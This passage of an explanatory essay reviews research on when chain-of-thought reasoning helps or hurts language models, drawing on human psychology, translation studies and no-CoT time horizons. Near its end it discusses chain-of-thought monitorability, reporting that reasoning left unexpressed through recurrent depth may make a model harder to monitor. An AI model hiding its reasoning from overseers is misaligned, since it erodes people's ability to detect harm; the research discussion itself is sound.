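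Explaining is less straightforward than combining two facts, because it has no obvious premises. Lombrozo suggests that some of the premises are built into how people explain. For instance, people tend to favour explanations with few root causes, meaning causes that are themselves unexplained. This preference acts as an unstated premise, even if the person could never have put it into words. If evolution or experience has fitted the preference to the world, the conclusion will often be right. Lombrozo acknowledges that nothing guarantees this. Even a false explanation, though, can help someone notice that two of their beliefs conflict.

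On this account, thinking is necessary because the consequences of what someone knows are endless, and a mind with limited time and memory can't work them all out in advance, so it works them out as it needs them. A language model has similar limits. It can't work out in training everything that its training data imply, and it can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass. Lombrozo expects artificial systems to differ more from people in this respect as they overcome such limits, or if they work on a narrow range of problems.

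She divides learning by thinking into corrective learning, in which people find a flaw in what they thought, and generative learning, in which they form an idea they didn't have before. Explaining while learning new categories is generative, because it makes people more likely to discover broad patterns in the examples. An example of corrective learning involves the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand devices such as zips and microwaves. After trying to explain how a device works, they judge their understanding more accurately, even if they still don't know how it works.

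Lombrozo describes GPT-4 as correcting a misconception without outside feedback when it took back its answer about 420 and 700. That may give GPT-4 too much credit, since its first answer may have been a poor guess rather than a settled belief. The model could make the same mistake if asked again in a new conversation.

### When words get in the way

Putting things into words sometimes makes people perform worse, which complicates the analogy between people and models. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reviews several kinds of task where this happens. In a well-known experiment from 1990, people who described a face they had just seen were worse at recognising it afterwards than people who hadn't described it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. A description such as "round face, short brown hair" fits many people, and concentrating on it may interfere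 with the visual memory of the face. The effect doesn't extend to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

Verbal overshadowing depends on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a later replication that found only a fraction of the original effect when people gave their description right after watching the video. With the original timing, the effect was close to its original size.

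Explaining can also mislead. When people learn to sort objects into two groups, asking them to explain encourages them to look for a simple rule. If the rule has arbitrary exceptions, people who explain learn more slowly and make more errors.

Researchers who study thought by having people talk while they work needed to know whether talking changes the thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that saying one's thoughts as they occur leaves performance unchanged, but having to explain them alters it. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance compared with working in silence, while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

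For people, putting thoughts into words seems to do little by itself. The benefit comes from the extra thinking that an explanation requires. Models differ in that they lose forward passes when they stop writing, whereas a person can keep thinking without talking.

In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't need it. The brain regions that handle language respond little when people do arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage can still solve such problems. Writing can still help someone who could think without it. But if Fedorenko and her colleagues are right, people don't depend on words for multi-step thinking the way the theorems about fixed layers suggest a model depends on tokens.

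### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

If the analogy between people and models holds, a chain of thought should hurt models on the tasks where verbal thinking hurts people. Liu and colleagues, including Lombrozo, tested this by adapting six such tasks from psychology for models and comparing answers with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Why verbal thinking may hurt people | What a chain of thought did to models |
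|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to describe | Lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 models, by 1.8 to 23.1 points |
| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | Lowered accuracy in all 6 models, by 2.0 to 14.4 points |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | Made all 3 models take 2.3 to 4.3 times as many rounds |
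| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could hold makes the conflict harder to see | Raised accuracy greatly in some models, lowered it slightly in others |
| Judging water levels in tilted glasses | Imagining the movement works better than words | No clear change in 5 models |
| Choosing the best of four flats | There are too many facts to keep in mind | Mostly raised accuracy, except in one model that often failed to answer |

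For the grammar task, the researchers generated strings from a finite automaton, showed the model 15 of them and asked whether a new string belonged with the rest. Half the new strings did, and the others had one wrong letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it used a chain of thought. The paper's headline figure is a drop of 36.3 points, but that is the difference between GPT-4o answering directly and another model, o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a chain lets a transformer run any finite automaton doesn't apply to this task, because the model first has to work out what the automaton is.

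In the face task, the model saw one face and had to find the same person among five others. The researchers matched all the faces on race, gender, age group, eye colour and three features of the hair, so a description of those features couldn't tell them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 94.8% with chain-of-thought reasoning, down from 97.8% without it. Two weaker models scored below chance with or without it, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person.

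In the task with exceptions, a model went through a list of ten vehicles for up to 15 rounds, guessing each vehicle's label and then being told whether it was right. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, and the earlier answers stayed in the context, so the model could look up the labels. GPT-4o did this when it answered directly, and had every label right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it was still getting about eight out of ten right after 15 rounds, which is the score it would get by using the one feature alone.

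When Liu and colleagues told the models to match the licence plates, they learned as quickly with a chain of thought as without one, so writing didn't in itself prevent them from finding the answer. Without that instruction, the models wrote about the wrong thing and then followed what they had written.

Losses like these are also evidence about the other views. If a chain of thought helped only by adding forward passes, it's hard to see why it would make GPT-4o so much worse at learning ten labels. If the model had settled each answer before writing, the chain should have made little difference. At least on these tasks, what the models wrote led them away from answers they could have given directly.

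Liu and colleagues attribute the results on the three remaining tasks to differences between people and models. The people in the original study of contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains a great deal of it. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had been the most accurate without a chain of thought, mostly got slightly worse with one, as people do. On the glasses task, people may draw on the experience of handling glasses, which models lack. The people choosing a flat saw 48 statements for four seconds each, while the models had every statement available throughout, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points with a chain of thought.

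These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately. The researchers also had to change the tasks, which they admit may account for the different results. They suggest that a model that had to rely on limited memory might choose flats as badly as people do when they deliberate. In the task with exceptions, the people in the original study explained each label after seeing the right answer, whereas the models reasoned before guessing.

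Liu and colleagues tested whether psychology had helped them find failures by comparing the 50 performance differences they measured with 378 from an earlier survey of chain-of-thought research. They drew 50 at random from the survey 100,000 times, and no draw showed a larger average loss than theirs. The evidence is weaker than this result suggests, because the 50 differences come from only six tasks and aren't independent. Still, someone looking for tasks where chain-of-thought hurts performance would do better to start with the psychology of overthinking than to pick tasks at random.

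### Later cases of harmful thinking

The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones may do better on all six tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped newer models with questions where the speaker's intended meaning differs from the literal one. But on trick questions about the scope of a word and on some questions about everyday physics, the model's first answer was sometimes right, and further thinking could lead it to abandon that answer.

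*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or want. The models failed more often when they deliberated for longer. Limiting the length of their thinking reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra text caused some of the failures and that longer thinking was not just a sign of harder questions. The models also tended to work backwards from the answer options, looking for a way to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option.

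The two results differ on social questions, perhaps because noticing that a remark isn't literal is a different skill from tracking what someone believes. They add to the tasks on which thinking can hurt a model. To test the analogy, researchers would also have to check whether people do worse on the same questions when they deliberate.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) comes closer to the trouble with faces. It found that models that produce both text and images can draw some things accurately from memory but can't describe them. A chain of thought made only of text can't use this information, because the model can't put it into words. The researchers suggest letting such models draw as part of their reasoning. People can also sketch a problem, and Chi and colleagues thought that drawing diagrams might help learners in much the same way as explaining does.

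### How far the comparison goes

Writing helps people reason because they can hold only a little in working memory and can store the rest on paper. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares a chain of thought to the notebook someone uses for a mathematical problem. Models also benefit from storing intermediate results, but doing so helps them get around their limited number of layers rather than a shortage of memory.

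The same paper tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Lombrozo notes that people who spend longer on such puzzles are more likely to get them right. Reasoning in writing also helped the ChatGPT models, but they solved most of the puzzles even when they had to give the shortest possible answer. They may have seen many similar puzzles in training and so had less need to reason in writing.

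A model can only add to its chain of thought, whereas a person writing an essay can cross out a sentence, move a paragraph or start again. Chi's students, who explained one sentence at a time aloud, couldn't redraft either. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like talking a problem through than writing about it, and the experiments on self-explanation are a closer match for it than the school studies of writing.

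People can also judge their own reasoning fairly well when they come back to it. In a study Lombrozo describes, participants assessed arguments without knowing that some were ones they had made earlier in the session. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time and their valid ones less often.

People gain something from making an explanation that they don't get from receiving one, if the advantage of 0.35 over ready-made explanations is right. Bisra's team attributes this advantage to retrieving what one knows and connecting it to the new material. A language model gets no such advantage from writing a chain itself, because its next pass is the same whether it wrote the earlier tokens or someone pasted them in. A better chain from elsewhere should therefore help at least as much as the model's own, provided the model can follow it. The weak models that Bachmann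 and colleagues tested did solve new problems when they continued a stronger model's work.

Teachers want students to remember what they have explained. Chi and colleagues held their sessions at least a week apart and took the results as a sign that the students had retained what they learned, although the students could look back at the passage and their notes during the final test. Writing a chain of thought doesn't change a model's parameters, so the result is available only while the text stays in the context and doesn't carry over to a new conversation. A developer can train a model on chains it has written, but then the training produces the lasting change. Lombrozo uses "learning" broadly enough to include arriving at a new answer, but a model that works out a sum in writing hasn't learned anything in the sense that matters to a school.

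Having a listener may also help people who explain things. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of students working in small groups, in which those who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations mostly made no difference. Stronger students may simply do more of the explaining, however. Lombrozo quotes the playwright Heinrich von Kleist, who thought that speaking to others helps us produce ideas. A speaker who sees or imagines a puzzled listener can fill in the missing step. Rewarding a reasoning model only for its answer and format gives it no incentive to write for a reader, and DeepSeek's attempt to make R1's chains of thought more readable slightly reduced its performance.

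## Which tasks gain from written reasoning, and how much models do without it

Liu and colleagues used the psychology of overthinking to find a few tasks on which a chain of thought makes models perform worse. Across many tasks, prompting models to write out their steps helps mostly with mathematics, logic and other work with symbols. But newer models can answer many such questions without written steps, so a task that needed a chain of thought in 2022 may not need one now.

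### Mathematics, logic and everything else

For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared a chain of thought with direct answering. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers.

| Kind of task | Average change with a chain of thought, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as sorting words or tracking objects | +14.2 |
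| Mathematics | +12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | +6.9 |
| Everything else | +0.7 |

Published results may overstate the benefit, since researchers are more likely to write up a technique that works. But Sprague and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On questions about common sense, everyday language and reading comprehension, a chain of thought made little or no difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly affected which tasks gained.

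"To CoT or not to CoT?" defines a problem as symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 fits into arithmetic. One CommonsenseQA question that doesn't meet this definition is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could translate that into formal logic, but there is no agreed way to do it. Some tasks fall in between, such as a set of murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and the opportunity. That rule is formal, but judging from the story whether someone had a motive takes common sense. Written reasoning produced moderate gains on tasks of this kind.

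Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning. The equals sign is a crude marker, and it depends partly on the response, so a chemistry question may land in the first group only because the model calculated something. The result therefore shows that writing helps when the model calculates, but it's less useful for predicting which questions will gain. For questions outside mathematics, the researchers found no feature that predicted a gain.

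Chain of thought sometimes improved results on knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, though the difference was usually small or absent. Across the 13 sets of questions in these areas, it brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 pairings of a model with a set. Of these gains, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, where mathematics explains most of the improvement. Another 10 were on StrategyQA, whose questions were designed to need several steps, and 6 were on the murder mysteries and similar puzzles. Because they were making so many comparisons, the researchers used a very strict threshold for significance, so they will have missed some small gains.

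Several of the exceptions in the published literature involve symbols. One task asks whether a series of movements brings you back to where you started, which mostly requires counting steps, though it seems spatial. The MMLU questions on moral scenarios each ask about two separate situations, so the model has to combine two answers. Other exceptions fit this explanation less well. Chain-of-thought prompting helped models state how confident they were, and on one private dataset it helped them evaluate dialogues, though it didn't help them score essays.

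### Making a plan and carrying it out

In a chain of thought on a word problem, a model works out what to calculate and then does the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps by having models first write a plan in a formal language, which for mathematics was a short Python program. For the cafeteria problem, the plan would be to subtract 20 from 23, store the result, and add 6 to it. The researchers compared five arrangements.

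| Arrangement | What the model writes before the answer | What does the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing | The model, at once |
| Chain of thought | Its reasoning in ordinary language | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then direct answer | The program | The model, at once |
| Plan, then chain of thought | The program and the working | The model, step by step |
| Plan, then tool | The program | A Python interpreter or a theorem prover |

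On many of the tasks, writing a plan and then answering gave only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. Models usually needed to write out the working too, especially in mathematics. In most cases they did better still when a separate program carried out the plan. Sprague and colleagues describe a chain of thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such a program, because it makes mistakes the program wouldn't but also works on problems the program can't handle.

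This is good evidence that the text serves as working memory. A plan is relevant to the problem, and writing it gives the model many extra forward passes, but the plan lacks the intermediate results. If extra passes or a clear statement of the problem were enough, the plan alone should have produced more of the gain.

Common-sense questions may gain so little from written reasoning because they leave the model little to keep track of. To answer the StrategyQA question of whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, the model has to recall roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, but comparing the two dates is trivial.

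### What a fair comparison needs

A chain of thought takes more computation than a direct answer, which may account for some of its advantage. For this reason, Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point gain on other tasks as a success. They suggest letting the model answer directly under several different prompts and combining the answers. If a chain of thought is 200 tokens long and a direct answer is 5, the model could give 40 direct answers in the same number of tokens. Suppose it picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. A vote among 40 answers would usually be right if the errors were independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. Voting doesn't help if every direct answer is a blind guess, as on a long enough version of the box problem. So the difference in computation is a much stronger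 reason to doubt small gains than to doubt a gain of 60 points.

Training also affects how well models do with and without a chain of thought. The Qwen3 models that failed He and colleagues' tracking task without a chain, for instance, had probably never learned to do it in one pass. Turning off a reasoning model's chain of thought therefore shows only what that model can do without it, and a similar model may do much better after suitable training. Early work on chains of thought had the reverse problem, because nobody had trained those models to write good ones.

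Researchers also have to check that the model really answers directly, because a model told to answer immediately may still write a line or two of working first. Sprague and colleagues checked by recording where in each response the answer appeared. Direct answers are hard to separate from written reasoning when the answer is an essay or a program, because the model can work things out while writing it. For one benchmark with long answers, Sprague and colleagues had models write a separate plan first and showed the judge only the answer. The plan brought only a mild improvement, even though many of the questions involved reasoning.

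### Reasoning models and translation

In Sprague and colleagues' tests, models wrote out steps because a prompt told them to, and questions about knowledge gained little unless they involved mathematics. Training a model to reason in writing seems to extend the benefit to at least one other kind of task. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps such models recall facts that they can't produce directly.

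Translation is hard too, but the longer training doesn't seem to have helped there. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models translate English texts into nine languages, with and without a chain of thought, and scored the results with an automatic metric. The last column of the table gives the average number of times the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively" per chain, which the researchers took as signs that it was considering another translation.

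| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without | Signs of reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | 0.012 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 0.107 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language; the exception was Claude's translation into Persian, which improved slightly. Most of the losses were small. R1's average fell by 3.8 points, but about two-thirds of that came from Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its score for translation into Chinese fell from 79.3 to 70.4. Unequal computation can't explain these results, since it would have favoured the versions with reasoning.

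Rajaee and colleagues blame the form of the chains, in which the models translated the text segment by segment and rarely went back or considered an alternative. The table only weakly supports this explanation. Command A reconsidered far more often than the others and still lost a point, while Claude almost never reconsidered and lost the least. Counting two English words is also a rough measure of exploration.

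A simpler reason may be that a translation already serves as a scratchpad. When a model translates the tenth sentence, it can read the source text and its own translation of the first nine. A chain of thought that goes through the text in the same order repeats that work and gives the model an extra chance to commit to a bad phrase. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Giving the two open models better chains written by other models didn't reliably improve their translations. Claude's chains helped R1 but not Command A. In competition mathematics, by contrast, Bachmann and colleagues found that weak models solved new problems after reading part of a stronger model's chain.

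Rajaee and colleagues then trained a model on a different kind of chain, consisting of a rough draft, a revision for accuracy, a revision for fluency and a final version. Revision substantially improved fewer than 10% of the 320,000 chains they started with, because the first draft was usually already good. They kept 28,000 in which revision had helped. A model trained on these translated better than one trained on translations alone. This comparison is fairer than switching reasoning on and off, because both models were trained for the way they answered.

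It's less clear that the reasoning itself causes the gain. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) also reports that training on some kinds of chain beats training on translations alone, but attributes the gain mainly to the translation attempts inside the chains. Using the stronger model to improve the translations in the training data, or to produce more of them, worked better than adding chains. With that approach, the trained model also didn't have to write extra text each time. Rajaee and colleagues also found that the quality of the final translations in the training data mattered more than the quality of the reasoning.

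In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), general-purpose models translated a little better when their budget of thinking tokens rose from very small to slightly larger, but larger budgets brought no further improvement. Models fine-tuned for a particular field kept improving with larger budgets on texts from that field, though mostly not on other texts. The researchers also made models continue past the point where they would have stopped, by inserting a single "wait", and this consistently made the translations worse. Harder texts can't explain the decline, because the researchers imposed the extra reasoning. The decline may still come from interrupting the model rather than from the added length.

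Slator's *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation*, a trade report on the work by Rajaee and colleagues, mentions a result that suggests reasoning may help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only entrant with reasoning turned on, came first in most language pairs at WMT25, an annual translation competition. But it was also a very strong model, and the competition didn't include the same model without reasoning, so it may have won in spite of its chain of thought.

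### How long a task fits into one answer

Translation shows where models gain nothing from writing. A different question is how much they can do without it on tasks where writing used to be essential. *Think Fast*, a study from 2026, measures this in human time: how long would the problem take a person? *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the method to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.)

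The researchers tested Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks, with about 29,000 questions in total. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token, so the model can't work through the problem as it writes. The researchers also checked for hidden reasoning and found that Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses in one set of runs.

Each question has an estimate of how long it would take a person. After correcting for lucky guesses, the researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. Its form is

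$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model correctly answers a question that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply this chance falls as questions get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon.

For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, $h$ was 3.0 minutes. For Astra, the same method gives 2.5 hours, but the researchers don't believe this figure. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks that it could fail, so the fitted curve is very flat ($k$ is about 0.28). By that curve, Astra should answer 65% of questions that take a person 15 minutes and 35% of questions that take a person 25 hours. The 35% is hard to believe, and it comes from extending the curve far beyond most of the data.

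To get a more sensible estimate, the researchers invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, and the chance of success on a 25-hour task to about 8%. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the model's best results. The researchers think the true horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes.

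One reader objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the invented failures. Judging by the plotted results, he thought Astra might well answer at least half of a new set of questions that take people two to four hours. He would conclude only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes. This seems right, since the middle estimate is more than an hour with one invented benchmark instead of ten, and can be as low as 13 minutes with twenty. The 80% horizon, the length of task at which Astra succeeds four times in five, changes much less. It is 1 minute without the invented benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

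The horizons alone don't show that Astra is better than GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's margin of error runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, which includes the whole range the researchers consider likely for Astra. The individual benchmark scores are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and on average it scored 19.5 points higher. The table shows ten of these benchmarks.

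| Task, answered directly | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

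In 2022, PaLM scored below 20% on GSM8K when it answered directly. Astra scores 97% on GSM1k, which has similar problems, so a chain of thought could add at most three points. The large gains that Sprague and colleagues measured on school mathematics are therefore specific to the models of that time. A current version of their survey would presumably find the gains on harder problems.

Some extra computation still helps Astra even when it says nothing. On the competition mathematics, 500 counting tokens raised its score by 12.4 points.

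What remains difficult is fairly specific. In a sudoku or a KenKen, each number restricts the others, so a solver usually has to fill in some cells before it can work out the next. On the KenKen puzzles, Astra's 50% horizon was about 15 seconds. On a test of spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions, it was 2.6 hours. A person would presumably need a long time for that test mainly because there is so much to read, and a transformer takes in the whole record at once. This fits the argument about layers. It also means that human time mixes two things, the amount of material and the number of steps that have to follow one another, and only the second should require written reasoning. (The appendix to the post suggests comparing GPT-5.5's 3 minutes with the median over the 16 benchmarks that give a usable horizon for Astra. It puts this median at 2 to 3 minutes, but the horizons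 it lists give about 4.)

### Running the same layers again

A model that reasons more without writing has to do so in its internal states. One way to achieve this is to train the network to make better use of its layers. In work from 2024, Yuntian Deng and two colleagues trained models to do the written steps internally. Sprague and colleagues read the success of that work as a hint that models may not be making full use of the tokens they write. The other way is to give the network more steps in each forward pass.

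Adding layers does this but makes the network bigger. Recurrent depth, also called looping, runs some of the existing layers several times before the model produces its next token. In the notation used for a forward pass at the beginning,

$$G(x) = D(C(B^{r}(A(E(x)))))$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are groups of layers, and $B^r$ means that the model runs group $B$ $r$ times, each time on its own previous output. Suppose a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 of them four times. Its internal states then go through 120 updates in a row, although it stores the parameters of only 60 layers.

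Like a chain of thought, a loop lets the network build on an earlier result. But a loop carries the whole internal state from one round to the next, while a chain of thought has to fit everything new at each step into a token. A loop could therefore keep several possible answers open at once, which is hard to do in a single token, but it leaves no written steps for people to read.

Looping doesn't by itself remove the limit on what a model can do in one pass. If $r$ is the same for every problem, the network is deeper but still has a fixed depth. In the box problem, doubling the depth would square the number of swaps a network could in principle merge, but that number would still be limited. A chain of thought can grow as long as the problem requires, and to match that, a looped network would have to vary $r$ with the problem's difficulty.

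Shortly before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. According to Fortune, the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, and it leaves part of the model's reasoning unexpressed. Each extra round of recurrence takes more computation, so the saving presumably comes from writing fewer tokens, or from using a smaller network to get the same results.

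OpenAI has published less about the design than about its possible consequences. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, doesn't mention recurrent depth but acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm, in this case from its chain of thought. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

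Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, examined the reports about Astra. According to Sify, he warned against concluding that the model is harder to monitor because it reasons in loops, since nothing public confirmed it, and pointed out that looping has appeared in research for years. OpenAI denied the connection. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the decrease in monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent and not to "architecture changes", which Gizmodo took to mean recurrent depth.

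Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Korbak co-wrote, examined how well models reason without a chain of thought. This ability improved with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any training in reasoning) and with "some architectural changes". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

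The first finding suggests that models will be able to do more without writing because they get better at predicting text, even if nobody trains them to. It agrees with the results from 2023, in which larger models depended less on their chains of thought. The second finding is compatible with what Korbak said in September, because he was explaining why people could learn less from Astra's chain of thought, while the November finding was about how well models reason when they write none. A model might gain the ability to solve a problem without writing and still write out its reasoning when it has the chance.

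The two measures are related, though. OpenAI studied reasoning without a chain of thought because it treats that ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A design change that lets a model do more without writing should make it at least a little harder to monitor. Korbak's explanation could still be right if better prediction accounts for most of Astra's new ability and looping for little of it. Testing that would take two versions of the model, one with loops and one without, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

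## Whether models gain from explaining, reviewing and summarising their own work

Looping gives a network extra steps without any text. Many systems instead have a model write more, by explaining an answer or a document, reviewing an attempt, or summarising a long record. This uses extra tokens and often extra attempts, and in some well-known experiments the model also had help from an answer key. Any of these could raise a score even if the model learned nothing from what it wrote.

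### Explaining before or after the answer

In *e-SNLI* (2018), Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues trained networks much smaller than today's language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain the decision. A network that answered first and explained afterwards was right 83.96% of the time. Networks that wrote the explanation first and based their answer on it were right 81.59% or 81.71% of the time, depending on the design.

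The explanations were better when they came before the label. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), when one explanation-first model predicted the right label, its explanation was correct 49.8% of the time, significantly more often than when the label came first. Camburu and colleagues thought the small loss of accuracy was worth accepting for more trust that the model was right for the right reasons, but a model that reaches about half of its correct labels through faulty explanations doesn't justify much trust.

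Shiyuan Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, compared ChatGPT's accuracy when it explained before answering and when it answered before explaining. The model classified 100 film reviews as positive or negative and explained each answer by scoring every word from −1 to 1. It was right 85% of the time when it explained first, 88% when it answered first, and 92% when it didn't have to explain.

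The gap between 88% and 92% can't come from the explanation, because the model wrote it after answering. Before the answer, the two conditions differed only in their prompts, one of which was longer and asked for more. If a change of prompt can lower accuracy by four points, it could also account for the three-point difference between the two orders, which amounts to three reviews. The form of the explanation may matter as well. The researchers suspect that word scores can't capture the reasoning this task needs, so a model that has to base its verdict on them does worse. In "not a bad film", for example, "bad" gets a negative score on its own, though the phrase is mild praise. A chain of thought that works through the whole phrase wouldn't have this problem.

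### Explanations as worked examples

A model's explanation of one question can also go into the prompt for another. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions with their answers and had it explain each answer. They kept an explanation only if it led the model to the same answer. They then put five of these examples before each test question. In a second version, the model wrote several explanations for each example and the researchers picked one at random.

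| Worked examples in the prompt | MedMCQA (medicine) | MedQA (medicine) | StrategyQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| With explanations by people | 53.1% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| With the model's own explanations | 53.2% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, chosen from several versions | 56.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| The same, but explaining wrong answers | 56.0% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

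In the last row, the researchers gave the model random wrong answers to explain, and the resulting examples worked almost as well. So the model can't have been learning medicine from the examples. Zhao and colleagues think that the phrasing matters more, and that examples work best when they resemble explanations in the model's training data.

Their tests with other models support this. Llama2-7B, a small open model, scored 30.6% with its own explanations, 28.4% with none, 27.3% with explanations written by people, and 18.1% with those of the much stronger GPT-3.5. Across pairs of models, accuracy was higher when the examples shared more words and phrases with what the student model would have written itself. The weak models discussed earlier did benefit from a stronger model's chain of reasoning, but that chain dealt with the problem they had to solve. Examples about other questions can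 only show a way of reasoning, and Llama2-7B apparently couldn't imitate GPT-3.5's.

StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so 46.8% is worse than random guessing. Some of the improvement may come from examples that taught the model to give a definite answer in the expected form.

### Explaining a conversation line by line

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) took the idea for *Self-Explanation Prompting Improves Dialogue Understanding in Large Language Models* from Chi's work with students. They gave GPT-3.5 long conversations in which a customer books trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants, and asked it to list what the customer wanted. In one, the customer needs to reach a café by 12:45. The model recorded 12:45 as the taxi's departure time when it answered directly, but correctly recorded it as the arrival time when it first explained each line of the conversation.

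They tried several instructions on the same set of conversations, MultiWOZ.

| Instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer the questions | 35.9% |
| Think step by step | 27.6% |
| First understand the conversation | 36.5% |
| First make a plan | 39.2% |
| First summarise the conversation | 41.0% |
| First explain every line | 44.4% |

Extra text can't be the whole reason for the gain, because thinking step by step also adds text and lowered the score. The task needs little reasoning. The details are all in the conversation, and the hard part is collecting every one and matching it to the right booking. An instruction to go through every line makes the model less likely to skip one.

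But explaining every line also repeats most of the conversation just before the answer. Repetition alone can help, as Greenblatt found with repeated questions. Having the model copy out the conversation without explaining it would help separate the two effects. The benefit also varied. The score rose from 51.9% to 63.7% on a task of choosing the system's next action, but the gain was under three points on the other four sets of conversations.

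### Training on explanations

All these gains last only as long as the text is in the context. For a lasting change, a developer has to alter the model's parameters, and explanations can serve as training data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a loop for this:

1. The model answers thousands of questions, with a chain of thought before each answer.
2. The software keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
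3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes a chain that leads to it. The software keeps the chain but deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

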